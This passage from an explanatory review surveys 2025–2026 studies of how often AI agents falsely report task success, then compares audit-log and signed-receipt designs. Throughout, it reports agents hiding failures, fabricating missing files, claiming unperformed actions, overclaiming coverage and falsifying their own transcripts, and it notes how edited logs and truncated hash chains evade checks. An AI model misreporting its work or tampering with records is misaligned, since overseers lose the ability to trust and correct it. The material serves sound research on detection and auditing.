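Smyth and colleagues caution against applying their rates to agent work in general. They used only five jobs, which they developed mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, so the results may be biased against that model. They also chose large, tangled collections of files, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce overclaiming, so the rate could be much lower in a short job with few files. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. If they overclaim more when they believe nobody is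 watching, the measured rates are too low.

### Search agents that stop before checking everything

Ko, Kim and colleagues found in *When Is Enough Not Enough?* (2026) that agents doing web research also often leave their checking unfinished. They used 215 questions from existing benchmarks, each with at least three separate conditions that the answer had to meet. In each run, a second model recorded whether the search results supported, refuted or left open each condition for each candidate answer, and whether the agent's reasoning treated that condition as met. An answer is "underverified" if the agent settles on it while any condition is refuted or unsupported.

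In an example from Ko and colleagues, the agent answers a question with Drake, the musician. The search results support one of the question's four conditions. The agent asserts another without evidence, overlooks a result that contradicts a third, and never checks the last. Ko and colleagues also describe a fourth type of error, in which the agent repeats fruitless searches until it gives up and answers anyway.

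Underverified answers ranged from 52.1% of the total for Tongyi DeepResearch to 94.9% for ASearcher. Human annotators who reviewed a sample agreed with the ledger's verdicts 93% of the time. Answers that were correct but underverified made up 19.1% of Tongyi DeepResearch's total, and a benchmark that grades only the answer would give them full credit.

These rates don't strictly measure false reporting, because an agent that names Drake implies that he fits but may never tell the user that it checked every condition. To test whether agents simply lose track, Ko and colleagues also showed them an up-to-date ledger as they worked. For a basic search agent built on gpt-oss-120b, the ledger cut the underverified share from 76.3% to 49.8% and raised accuracy from 39.1% to 50.7%. Forcing the same agent to keep searching cut the underverified share almost as much, to 52.9%, but raised accuracy only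 to 41.3%. For Tongyi DeepResearch, the ledger cut the share only from 52.1% to 51.4%, so losing track can't be the whole explanation.

More recent models show similar results. *MExAS* (2026), a benchmark of exhaustive searches through large document collections, includes an audit of 300 final messages. Of the 200 messages from GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, 184 did not acknowledge that the search might be incomplete. One of the exceptions stated that the agent had individually reviewed only 6,150 of 145,478 records. Of the 100 messages from Claude Opus 5.5, 72 acknowledged possible gaps and another 27 gave a caveat about the agent's method. The audit covers all the runs, not just those known to have missed something, so a message that didn't mention gaps wasn't necessarily misleading. In OverclaimBench, Claude Opus 5 also admitted gaps far more often than the GPT-5.6 models.

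### Broken tools and missing files

For *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) wrote 200 tasks in fields such as medicine, law and economics, each with an obstacle that made success impossible, and gave them to 11 models. The instructions never encouraged the agent to lie. GPT-5 judged whether the final answer disclosed the problem.

| Obstacle | What counted as concealment | Average | Range across models |
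|---|---|---|---|
| The tool for reading the file is broken | Answering without mentioning the failure | 62.5% | 27.5–97.5% |
| The file doesn't contain the answer | Answering without saying so | 76.4% | 55.0–90.0% |
| The file won't open, but one with a similar name will | Using the other file without saying so | 53.6% | 2.5–90.0% |
| There is no download tool | Not reporting the failed download | 72.1% | 30.0–97.5% |
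| The file to download doesn't exist | Not reporting the failed download | 60.7% | 0–82.5% |

In the two download tasks, agents sometimes wrote the missing document themselves and saved it under the requested name. They passed off their own version as real in 22.3% of the runs with no download tool and 45.0% of the runs where the file didn't exist. GPT-5 never did so when the file didn't exist. It often wrote a substitute in those runs, but labelled it as synthetic, which Guo and colleagues count as honest. When the download tool was missing, however, GPT-5 failed to report 72.5% of the failed downloads.

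No agent could complete these tasks as asked, so the percentages are shares of failures, comparable to the 35.6% from tau2-bench rather than the 7.0%. Because every claim of success was false by design, the experiment can't show how often such claims are false in ordinary use.

The wording of the tasks accounts for part of the concealment. Many required an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list, which left little room to mention a broken tool. When Guo and colleagues removed that requirement for three models in the first two task types, concealment fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, from 95.0% to 72.5% for Kimi K2 and from 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM-4.5. In a separate test, they told the same models not to guess and to report anything unusual, and the rates fell to between 25% and 50%. These are 2025 models, so the rates are out of date, but an agent asked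 to reply only with a number still has little room to report a problem.

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave newer models a more realistic test, using 477 tasks adapted from AppWorld chores. Each task put the agent under some kind of pressure, such as a corrupted file, a limit on how often it could query a service, or a warning about the agent's future use. An AI judge compared each report with what the agent had seen by that point, and did not count honest failures as deception. Among nine models, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of deception. GPT-6 Astra had few deceptive runs, and Claude Opus 5 had none among the runs where the judge reached a clear verdict.

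In one of these tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its query limit before deleting any emails and then reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. In another, agents had to forward a return label to the user's friend, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user this. Another wrote its own text file, sent it under the original filename and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second agent scored higher for completing the task.

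The result for Claude Opus 5 is hard to reconcile with OverclaimBench, where the same model misled the reader in 59% of its incomplete reviews. The two rates have different denominators, since Zhang and colleagues also count runs in which nothing went wrong. The difference in tasks may also matter. An unreadable attachment or an exhausted quota usually produces an error message that the agent can report, while an unopened file produces none. A model could therefore be good at disclosing errors but poor at noticing what it skipped.

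### Why different tasks give different rates

On obstructed tasks, the failure rate $f$ is at or near 1, so these tests mainly measure $h$, the share of failures that an agent hides. On long tasks, $f$ depends largely on when the agent decides to stop. The OverclaimBench agents left 67.9% of their reviews incomplete although nothing prevented them from finishing. Agents mostly succeed on ordinary tasks such as those in tau2-bench, so even a fairly high $h$ produces few false reports. If an agent hides half of its failures ($h = 0.5$) and reports every success, 2.6% of its success messages are false when it fails 5% of its tasks, and 33% are false when it fails half of them.

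Whether the agent can see the failure also matters. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) includes experiments in which the failure is hidden from the agent. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received a forged success response, and declared the job finished without checking the order's status. Its report matched its transcript, so finding the error required checking the order itself.

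That study measures the share of completion declarations that were wrong, for which tau2-bench gives only an estimate. Four of the six agents that worked from the text of web pages declared completion in nearly every run with an intervention, and 54–85% of those runs had failed. The other two, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, declared completion in only about 65% of such runs, but 55% and 58% of their declarations were still wrong.

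Failures can be hard to see even when nothing interferes with the task. *DevicesWorld* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that span several devices, describes agents that check whether a file exists or a command returned successfully, but not whether the contents are right. Others save or send something and declare the task complete without checking that the change lasted. Both kinds of agent have some evidence for their claim, unlike an agent that reports success after an error message.

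The same models can make false reports at different rates under different conditions. For *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), researchers took away both an agent's ability to carry out a task and its responsibility for it. False reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% of responses, with increases in all nine deployments tested. Some of the rise may come from a misunderstanding, because an agent relieved of a task could use "completed" to mean it has nothing left to do.

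Finally, the rate of wrong reports depends on what the researchers count as failure. In *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026), agents help simulated patients obtain care, for example by ordering a walker from a supplier. Fourteen recent models achieved every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs (46.7%). In 254 of those, the agent broke a rule, often by acting without a permission it needed, so only 33.8% of runs passed every check. If an agent orders the walker without the patient's consent and reports that the order is in place, the report counts as accurate when researchers check only the order, but as a false success when they also check consent.

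## How often reports are wrong in real use

In everyday work, nobody has fixed the right answer in advance, so researchers have to estimate how often reports are wrong by counting user complaints or by checking the claims in transcripts themselves. Three 2026 studies of coding agents each use one of these methods. All three draw on the SWE-chat collection, so they aren't independent samples. Claude models produced about 95% of the responses labelled by model in that collection, so the results are weak evidence about other companies' agents. Because the studies cover only coding agents, they are also weak evidence about work other than programming.

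### What developers complained about

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, combined SWE-chat with a larger set of chat histories that developers had exported with SpecStory and saved in public repositories. This gave them 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories, from September 2024 to April 2026. They looked for episodes in which the developer objected to or corrected something the agent had done.

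GPT-5.4 read each session as a whole and wrote up every such episode with quotations from the conversation. In a second pass, the same model checked whether the quotations supported the write-up. This check was needed because an early inspection had shown that the first pass often flagged departures from good practice that the developer hadn't minded. The second pass discarded almost half of the 29,896 candidates, leaving 16,118. Two human reviewers judged 93% of a sample of 200 to be genuine.

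GPT-5.4 labeled 22.58% of the episodes (about 3,640) as "inaccurate self-reporting", which covers announcing success, completion or readiness too soon. Typically, the agent says that an upload, test or deployment worked, and the developer's next message shows that it didn't. The only more common labels were for breaking an explicit instruction (38.33%) and misreading what the developer wanted (26.95%). An episode could have several labels. In more than a quarter of the episodes with inaccurate self-reporting, the agent had also broken an instruction, for example by reporting that it had met a requirement when the required file was missing.

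The 22.58% is a share of complaints. Calculating an error rate would require knowing how many reports the agents wrote and how many of the false ones developers noticed, which Tang and colleagues did not set out to measure. The share can also rise or fall while agents misreport just as often. Suppose that 23 of every 100 complaints are about false reports. If agents made a third fewer mistakes of every other kind, there would be about 74 complaints, and 31% of them would be about false reports.

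The count also includes an episode only if the developer objected in the chat. It leaves out problems that someone quietly fixed in the editor and false reports that nobody caught. The 3,640 episodes average about 18 per 100 sessions. One session can contain several episodes, so at most about 18% of sessions included a complaint of this kind.

### A rising share of a falling total

Tang and colleagues also tracked the complaints from February 2025 to April 2026. The overall rate fell by about 0.8 episodes per 100 user messages each month, while the share labelled inaccurate self-reporting rose. False reports can become rarer even as their share of complaints rises. For example, if complaints fall from 10 to 5 per 100 messages and the self-reporting share rises from 20% to 25%, complaints about false reports fall from 2 to 1.25 per 100 messages.

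The evidence for the rise is weak. The rise is statistically significant when the team pools all the sessions, but not within code-editor sessions or command-line sessions alone. A changing mix of the two could produce the pooled rise. Command-line sessions, where developers tend to hand over larger jobs, are concentrated in the later months, and self-reporting accounts for more of the complaints there (26.66%, against 20.36% in editors). If command-line sessions grew from 10% to 60% of all complaints and self-reporting's share stayed the same within each setting, its pooled share would rise from 21.0% to 24.1%.

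The separate trends for editor and command-line sessions both point upward, so a real increase is possible. The evidence is firmer for broken instructions, whose share of complaints rose significantly in both settings. The fall in the overall rate also needs some caution, because command-line sessions have fewer episodes per user message (0.051, against 0.132 in editors), so a shift towards them would lower the overall rate by itself. Yang and colleagues cite this study when they call unfaithful reporting a growing concern, but the separate trends are not enough to support that claim.

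### Checking 435 reports

Finding false reports that nobody challenged requires checking reports whether or not a user complained. Yang and colleagues did this separately from their taxonomy of admitted errors. They set aside the material they had used to develop their methods, then drew 500 SWE-chat sessions at random and were able to take one complete report from each of 467. They excluded 16 reports as out of scope and another 16 because they could not decide whether they were in scope, which left 435.

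One author compared each report with the conversation and tool records that came before it, and a second author verified the annotations. They labelled a claim faithful only if the records supported it for its scope, version and implied conditions. A missing test alone did not make a claim unfaithful. In one report, the agent described a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user scrolls down, but the saved code loaded more only when the user pressed a "Load more" button.

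Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim. Sixty-two contained one, 43 contained two and 57 contained three or more.

Errors tend to cluster in the same reports. Yang and colleagues tested an automated detector on 2,356 claims from 409 of these reports, and their published accuracy figures are consistent only if annotators labelled about 480 of the claims, a fifth of the total, as unfaithful. The reports averaged nearly six claims each, so randomly scattered errors would have affected roughly three-quarters of the reports. A developer who finds one false claim in a report therefore has good reason to check the rest.

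Small and serious errors count equally toward the 37.24%. One sampled report contained a wrong count, but the directory comparison it described was still usable. An agent can also complete a task but misdescribe a detail, so the figure is a poor measure of how much of the underlying work failed.

Yang and colleagues warn that the figure is "not a corpus-wide prevalence estimate", even for SWE-chat. They sampled one report per session, so a report from a long session with many reports was less likely to be selected than the only report in a short one. They kept all 435 reports in the denominator, although some claims remained unresolved and others may never have been extracted for checking, which would make the figure too low. Sessions that a developer abandoned may have left no log. The second author verified the first author's labels instead of labelling the reports independently, so there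 is no measure of how often two annotators would disagree. Sampling error, at about 4.5 percentage points either way, is a smaller concern.

Comparing the two studies gives a rough idea of how often developers don't object to unfaithful reports. Yang and colleagues built their taxonomy from 1,221 complaints that Tang's team had labelled inaccurate self-reporting, apparently all of those in SWE-chat. Tang's copy of the collection held 5,785 sessions, so at most 21% of sessions can have included such a complaint. Yang's annotators found an unfaithful claim in 37% of the sessions they sampled, though they checked only one report per session. If that sample is roughly typical, developers raised no objection in at least two-fifths of the sessions that contained an unfaithful report. They probably considered some of those errors too minor to mention and presumably missed others.

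### Thin reports and false reports

A report can leave out nearly everything the agent did without being wrong. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured how much of an agent's activity its report mentions, using 5,851 SWE-chat sessions with 355,942 tool calls. In the 5,115 sessions where they could match a report to a log, the report mentioned 9.4% of the actions on average. They also gave a language model only the report and asked it to reconstruct which types of action the agent had taken, such as reading files or running commands. The reconstructions had an average F1 score of 0.20, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing and invented entries.

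The method keeps the 9.4% low because it matches each claim to at most one action. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. Four claims can cover at most 7% of 59 actions. For example, an agent that writes "I renamed the function in all twelve files" gets credit for only one edit.

Omissions from a report were also a weak sign that the developer would later change or remove the agent's code. Reports from sessions where this happened left out only about 1.6 percentage points more of the log than reports from other sessions.

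Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure whether the claims were true. Simple rules, such as searching the log for a file named in the claim, produced 45.2% of the verdicts, and an AI judge produced most of the others. By this method, 35.3% of claims had no support in the log. To validate the judge, they hand-coded 99 of the claims it had judged, without seeing its verdicts. They agreed with it only 56% of the time (Cohen's kappa of 0.185). The judge had found support for 66 of the 99 claims, while they found support for 36.

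They therefore report the 35.3% figure but draw no conclusion from it. The 9.4% figure still holds, because an overly generous judge can only increase the number of actions that appear to have a matching claim.

The hand-coded result, 63 unsupported claims out of 99, can't replace the failed measure because the sample doesn't represent claims in general. It contained only claims that the rules could not classify, and the researchers had spread it across the judge's different verdicts. The result also doesn't show how many claims were false, since "unsupported" means only that no logged action backs the claim. One agent wrote "Created PR #117" after a session in which it inspected a test run and read some files but never issued the command that creates a pull request. Another wrote "All tests pass" when its commands had only searched the text of the test files. Both claims are suspect, but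 establishing whether they are false would require checking the pull request and running the tests.

A further result comes closer to the question of accuracy. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich asked whether reports describe what the agent did or what it had planned to do. They reduced the report $R$, the stated plan $P$ and the log $L$ to sequences of six broad action types, and defined a "repair" index:

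$$\text{Rep} = \frac{LCS(R,P) - LCS(R,L)}{|R|}$$

Here $LCS$ is the length of the longest common subsequence, meaning the longest series of items that occurs in both sequences in the same order, with gaps allowed. The index is positive when the report resembles the plan more than the log. They compared it with how far the agent had departed from its plan:

$$\text{Div} = 1 - \frac{LCS(P,L)}{|P|}$$

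Across the 2,327 sessions that had all three records, the median repair index was zero, but the index rose with divergence (rank correlation 0.548). The researchers interpret this as the agent's report drifting back towards the plan when the agent has abandoned it. Such a report would describe intended work as if it had happened.

Part of the correlation may come from the definitions, however. If the log contains the whole plan in order, then $\text{Div} = 0$, and any series that the report shares with the plan also occurs in the log, so the repair index cannot be positive. More generally,

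$$\text{Rep} \le \text{Div} \cdot \frac{|P|}{|R|},$$

so the highest value the index can take rises with divergence, whatever the agent writes. The six action types are also very coarse. A report that names the wrong file or the wrong test result would score exactly the same as an accurate one. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich themselves say that the result doesn't show reports to be inaccurate about outcomes.

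### What Anthropic measures

Anthropic publishes a system card, a document on safety and capabilities, with each new model. The cards contain several measures related to false reports, but the measures count different things.

In an automated behavioural audit, other AI models put a new model through simulated situations and score how it behaves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, reports that in such an audit the model was less likely than earlier ones to claim falsely that it had completed a task. This compares models under test conditions, so it shows a direction of change but not a rate for real use. The improvement also doesn't extend to honesty in general, since the same model was more willing than recent Claude models to follow an operator's instruction to assert something it knew to be false, if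 it judged the harm to be low.

The audit in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 measures whether the model misleads users, and separate tests check for passing on flawed results uncritically, overconfidence and lazy investigation. Separate tests are useful because a model can do well on one and badly on another. Opus 5 had the best overall audit results of any Anthropic model up to its release in July 2026, but Anthropic also found a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. A good overall score can also hide the model's misleading reports on unfinished reviews in OverclaimBench.

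Anthropic also monitors real use of the models by its own staff. For both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, it found certain kinds of misconduct, such as attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. This is not a rate of false reports, and it is measured per model output, so one long session can count hundreds of times. Some of the Mythos 5.1 cases involved a false statement about what the user had authorised, but not about whether the work was done.

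Secondary accounts of other cards add two more measures:

- **Honesty scores for coding agents.** According to *Section 4a*, a third-party summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model scored 10 out of 10 for honesty when it had a system prompt. An average score on a ten-point scale cannot be converted into a share of false reports.
- **Patterns in internal sessions.** *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) describes six recurring failures that Anthropic documented for Claude Mythos 5 in a review of 886 real sessions. They include skipping checks that would have cost almost nothing and presenting guesses as facts. A list of patterns tells a checker what to look for, but a rate would also require the number of sessions in which each one occurred.

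Anthropic reports an improvement for Mythos 5.1, while Tang and colleagues found a rising share of complaints. Both can be true, because that share can grow while false reports become rarer.

### Why 7%, 22.58%, 37% and 80% can all be true

The best-known figures from the controlled tests and the field studies have different numerators and denominators:

| Figure | What the researchers counted | Out of |
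|---|---|---|
| 7% | Runs that failed their check | Simulated customer-service runs that the agent declared successful |
| 22.58% | Complaints about inaccurate self-reporting | Developers' complaints about coding agents |
| 37.24% | Reports with at least one unfaithful claim | Sampled reports from real coding sessions |
| 80.4% | Reports that claimed full coverage or didn't mention the gap | Long file reviews that the agent left unfinished |

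One agent could produce all four percentages in the same month. Suppose it does 1,000 jobs and declares 900 of them successful, but 63 of those 900 (7%) actually failed. An auditor who reads all 1,000 reports finds at least one unfaithful claim in 370 of them (37%), mostly wrong details in jobs that otherwise succeeded. Users make 200 complaints, and 45 of them (22.5%) are about false reports. Fifty of the jobs were long reviews that the agent cut short, and in 40 of those (80%) the report left this out.

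A manager deciding whether to accept finished jobs without checking them would care most about the 63 failures, while a developer who plans to build on a report's details should pay more attention to the 370. Neither can work out the number they need from the complaints, since 45 complaints could come from an agent with 50 false reports or one with 500.

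## Keeping records that the agent cannot write or alter

Most of the studies so far treated the agent's log as a faithful record of the run. Someone checking an agent's work can't assume that, and first has to decide which records count as evidence, based on who wrote each one and who could have changed it. The writer may be the model, the harness, the service the agent acted on, or a separate logger that none of them controls.

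*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows why this matters with an invented firm that requires a person's approval before its agent emails a document outside the company. The agent sends a document to a press address. The agent's log holds a confirmation from the chat interface, under a user's account, and the mail gateway's log shows that the email went out. But the authorization server, which issues the approvals, has no record of one for this email. If the server's log is complete, the agent broke the policy. The confirmation doesn't count as an approval, because the agent's own software wrote it.

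A file's name doesn't show who wrote it. A test log in the workspace may come from the test program, or the agent may have written it with a file-editing tool. *Truthgate* (2026), a study of coding agents given impossible tasks, uses signed records of the agent's calls to tell the two apart. It also covers a common arrangement in which the transcript is stored on the agent's machine and the agent can edit it. An AI judge reading that copy caught a covert upload of a credential, but a single rewrite of the file fooled it. In the study's agent runs, no call named the transcript's folder. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that some agents in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, had falsified tool calls in their own transcripts, though only on a small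 scale.

### When the harness is the only writer

Even if the agent cannot write or alter the transcript, the harness is still the only software that writes it. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) audited 16 agent frameworks and found that none kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework's own software.

A harness can lose evidence without anyone tampering with it. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness for coding, accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sent three at once, the harness rejected the reply and prompted the model for a single call, but saved neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, the records lacked calls the model had made, for this reason or a similar one, yet each record looked complete. If the agent had reported that it tried to make three edits, a checker relying on that record might have concluded that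 the agent invented two of them.

Careful reading is a poor safeguard against tampering. Dai and colleagues changed one entry in each of 115 records and asked readers whether each record had been tampered with. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% and 10%.

Comparing the record with an outside ledger worked much better. Dai and colleagues placed one logger between the harness and the model to save every request and reply, and another on the machine to record every process started and file changed. An entry missing from the harness's record suggests an omission, while one that appears only in that record suggests a fabrication or a rewrite. With the comparison rules fixed in advance, this method found 64 of 66 planted alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 untouched records.

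Both loggers are necessary. In one test, the researchers modified a harness so that it changed failing test output to passing output before the model saw it. The model could then have reported a pass without fabricating anything, and the log of model traffic contained the same false result. The machine's log exposed all 11 cases because it recorded the test program's exit code, the number that signals whether a program succeeded or failed.

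### What to record for each call

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, propose recording eight kinds of information about each action, including the call the model proposed, the command that actually ran and what changed as a result. For checking reports, the most useful details are:

- The arguments, exactly as the harness passed them to the tool. A log entry for a sent email can't show that it went to Dana if it leaves out the address. Zhao found this gap in a draft internet standard for agent identity, whose minimum audit fields cover the requested action but not its recipient.
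- The full output and the exit code. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring software, has fields for a tool call's identifier, arguments and result, but it defines the result as what the tool returned "if execution was successful". A failed call needs its error recorded too.
- The time, and an identifier that links the call to other systems' records of it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with existing agent logs in which none of the logs included timestamps.
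- The version of the object, such as the commit that the tests ran on. *PersonaCodeBench* (2026), a benchmark of coding sessions, records this alongside the commands and their results.
- Every subagent's calls, with a link to the call that started the subagent.

Truncation can leave evidence out of a protected log. *Video2World* (2026), another coding benchmark, describes a shell tool that normally limits text output to 2,000 lines or 51,200 bytes and saves oversized output in a local file. If the harness logs only the text that reached the model, the log will omit any test failure in the truncated part. The checker then depends on the local file, which may be lost when someone clears the workspace.

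Tools can also shorten their results without any notice in the output. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) includes instructions for auditing the code that turns a tool's internal result into text for the model, and capped result lists are among the things to look for. Suppose a search tool stops after 100 matches, even though more exist, and prints "100 matches found". An agent that reports a total of 100 is wrong, but its transcript supports the claim. A log should therefore keep both the raw result, which helps establish whether the claim is true, and the text the model received, which helps establish whether the agent had reason to believe it.

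When subagent logs are missing, a checker can mistake a true claim about which files an agent read for a false one. The checker can also make the opposite mistake, because the main transcript may contain a subagent's message saying that it read its share of the files. That message appears in the same place as a tool result, but a model wrote it, so a checker who accepts it as a log entry is using one agent's report to confirm another's.

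### A signed receipt, field by field

A receipt compactly protects the record of a single call. It relies on a hash, a short string that a program computes from data. Any change to the data produces a different hash, and in practice nobody can find two inputs with the same hash. A plain hash doesn't prove who computed it, since someone who edits the data can hash it again. A keyed signature solves this by mixing a secret key into the calculation, so that only someone with the key can produce a valid result. HMAC is a standard way to do this.

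Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, builds receipts of this kind into a system called NabaOS. The software around the model runs the tool, signs and stores a receipt, and gives the model the tool's output with the receipt's identifier. The model never receives the key. For an email search, the receipt contains:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| `id` | A unique identifier that the agent can cite in its report |
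| `tool_name` | `email_search` |
| `input_hash` | A hash of the search parameters |
| `output_hash` | A hash of the tool's raw output |
| `result_count` | 3 |
| `facts` | Details extracted from the output, such as the sender "Alice" |
| `timestamp_ms`, `duration_ms` | When the call happened and how long it took |
| `signature` | The keyed signature |

If the agent tells the user that Alice sent five emails, the checking software looks up the cited receipt and finds a count of three. If the agent cites an identifier that has no receipt, the call it refers to never took place.

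The paper gives this formula for the signature, where $K$ is the secret key:

$$\text{signature} = \text{HMAC}_K(\text{id} \mid \text{tool name} \mid \text{input hash} \mid \text{output hash} \mid \text{timestamp})$$

Basu writes that changing the result count would invalidate the signature, but the paper's formula doesn't include the count or the extracted facts among the signed fields. Unless the software signs more than the paper shows, someone with write access to the stored receipts could change the count from 3 to 5 and the signature would still verify. The model can't do this through an ordinary tool call, but an agent with write access to the receipt store could.

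Keeping the raw output would fix most of this problem. A checker could hash the output, confirm that it matches the signed `output_hash`, and count the emails again. Signing every field would be simpler and is worth doing anyway, but if the software extracted the wrong count, the signature would cover that wrong count. With the raw output, a checker can find such a mistake and can also examine claims that the extracted facts don't cover, such as a misleading paraphrase. However, the operator would have to store and protect the contents of private emails.

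In Basu's tests, NabaOS detected 94.2% of fabricated tool references and 87.6% of wrong counts, and it raised false alarms on 4% of the clean responses. The tests used 1,800 prepared responses. Basu created the errors by editing correct responses, for example by changing "3 emails" to "5 emails", and real agents may make subtler mistakes. The benchmark has equal numbers of six types of error, and the detection rates for those types average 87%, which is hard to reconcile with the overall detection rate of 91%.

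The same key signs and checks an HMAC, so anyone who can verify these receipts can also forge them, including the operator and an outside auditor. The receipts help catch an agent's mistakes, but they offer little protection to a customer who distrusts the operator.

### Moving the signature away from the agent

Public-key signatures remove the need for a shared key. The signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check a signature but not to create one. The system's designer still has to decide where to put the signer.

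*Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) records tool calls through a proxy, a separate program that passes messages between the agent and its tools. The proxy's receipts show whether a call succeeded, the tool reported a failure, the server rejected the call before running it, or the server crashed during the call. Separating the last two cases is useful because a call may have taken effect before the server crashed, whereas a rejected call did not run. The proxy records only the traffic that passes through it, so an agent with direct command-line access can act without leaving a receipt.

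*CATP* (Zhou, 2026) describes a system that records the decision to allow an action before the action happens. Its records can show that a policy permitted a file edit, but not that the edit took place. In tests, Zhou also found two weaknesses that apply to receipts generally. The first version of the verification software accepted validly signed records whose tool name, decision or timestamp contradicted the log entry they came from, because it never compared the two. And one adapter joined a command's arguments with spaces before hashing them, so a single argument `a b` and two arguments `a` and `b` produced the same hash, and the signed receipt could not distinguish them.

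In the design that Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, calls Sello, the service that receives the call signs the receipt. If the mail service in the invoice example supported it, the process would go like this:

1. The agent sends its request with an authorization token, which contains a public encryption key belonging to the agent's owner.
2. The mail service sends the email, or refuses to.
3. The service writes a receipt with the type of action, hashes of the input and output, the result and the time.
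4. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it with its own private key and submits it to a public log.
5. The owner later searches the log for receipts linked to that token, checks the signatures and decrypts the contents.

Neither the agent nor its operator can forge such a receipt without the mail service's key, but the service can still lie or cooperate with a dishonest operator. If the agent never contacts a participating service, there is no receipt, and the owner can't tell whether the agent did nothing or acted elsewhere. The largest obstacle is adoption, which Figuera puts at zero in 2026, saying that services currently have no reason to issue these receipts.

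### Append-only logs and what they miss

Signing each receipt separately doesn't stop someone from deleting one. A hash chain makes many deletions visible by including the previous entry's hash in each new entry. If someone removes or changes entry 40, the hash stored in entry 41 no longer matches the entry before it.

No later entry protects the end of the chain. Zhou tested a log of 600 entries after an auditor had saved its state at entry 400 elsewhere. Cutting the log to 350 entries contradicted the auditor's copy, but cutting it to 550 passed every check. Someone with full control of the log can also rewrite the chain and recompute every hash. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes an audit log kept off the agent's machine, acknowledges that only a copy of the latest hash held outside the log would expose such a rewrite.

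Public logs commonly use a Merkle tree, which hashes entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs until a single root hash remains. A checker can use the root to confirm that an entry is in the log without downloading the rest. For a log with eight entries, this inclusion proof consists of three hashes, which the checker combines with the entry to recompute the root. For a million entries, it consists of about 20. If independent parties have saved the root, the log's operator can't quietly remove the entry. But the proof doesn't show that a search returned everything. In Figuera's example, a log returns ten receipts, all with valid proofs, when twenty exist.

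These structures also cannot reveal an action that nobody recorded. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to one harness and made the harness leave out a model reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14, and the chain passed verification in all 28. Zhao proves the general point by comparing two possible histories. In one, an agent sends two approved emails. In the other, it sends the same two and a third without approval, which it leaves out of its log. The log is identical in both, with the same signatures and hashes, so no check based only on this log can establish that a person approved every email.

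A checker can find the third email in the mail gateway's log. Another option is to set the list of expected records in advance. In *ClaimReceipt*, Zhu and Chang (2026) committed to 30 test runs before starting them. When they later withheld one run's final receipt, the verifier's verdict on coverage changed from "pass" to "inconclusive". This approach would suit a job with a known scope, such as reading twelve named invoices. It wouldn't help with an open-ended request to fix a bug, because nobody can list the necessary calls beforehand.

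### Choosing between the designs

| Design | Who has to be trustworthy | Reported cost | Omissions it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receipts from the agent's own software (Basu) | The operator and the tools | Under 15 ms per response | Calls the report doesn't mention |
| Signing proxy (Maxwell) | The host machine, the proxy and the tools | No separate figure for signing | Proxied calls missing from the report |
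| Signed permission before each action (Zhou) | The host machine, the harness and the signer | About 85 ms per call | Deletions before the last outside checkpoint |
| Receipts from the receiving service (Figuera) | The service | About 0.45 ms of the service's computing time per call, plus submission to the log | Calls missing from the agent's own log, if the search returns their receipts |
| Hash-chained log with public checkpoints (Bindschaedler and colleagues) | The recorder, up to each checkpoint | 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, plus $2.30 per 100,000 events | Deleted entries, but not events that never reached the log |
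| Outside ledger (Dai and colleagues) | Whoever runs the ledger | 2.78 times the storage of the original records | Messages and processes missing from the harness's record |

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured a median delay of 8.3 ms for checking and recording each action before it ran, about a tenth of Zhou's figure. The two figures come from different machines and cover different work, so the comparison is only rough. Either delay is small beside a model call that takes several seconds.

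For a company checking its own agents, the outside ledger is probably the best choice, because it is the only design in the table that recorded both what reached the model and what ran on the machine. Most services that agents act on already keep logs too, and a mail gateway's delivery log, for example, is independent evidence even if it is unsigned. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain sufficient for internal audits if it is kept on storage that nobody can overwrite. They reserve public checkpoints for disputes between organisations that haven't agreed on a neutral party. The model provider's records can serve as a further check. Dai and colleagues retrieved one provider's stored copies of 708 model calls, and every copy matched their ledger exactly.

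Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically, starting in December 2027 or August 2028 depending on the type of system. But as Zhao points out, the article doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. If the harness is the only writer, a system could therefore have the required logs and still leave an outside auditor with nothing to compare them against.

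### What a genuine receipt leaves open

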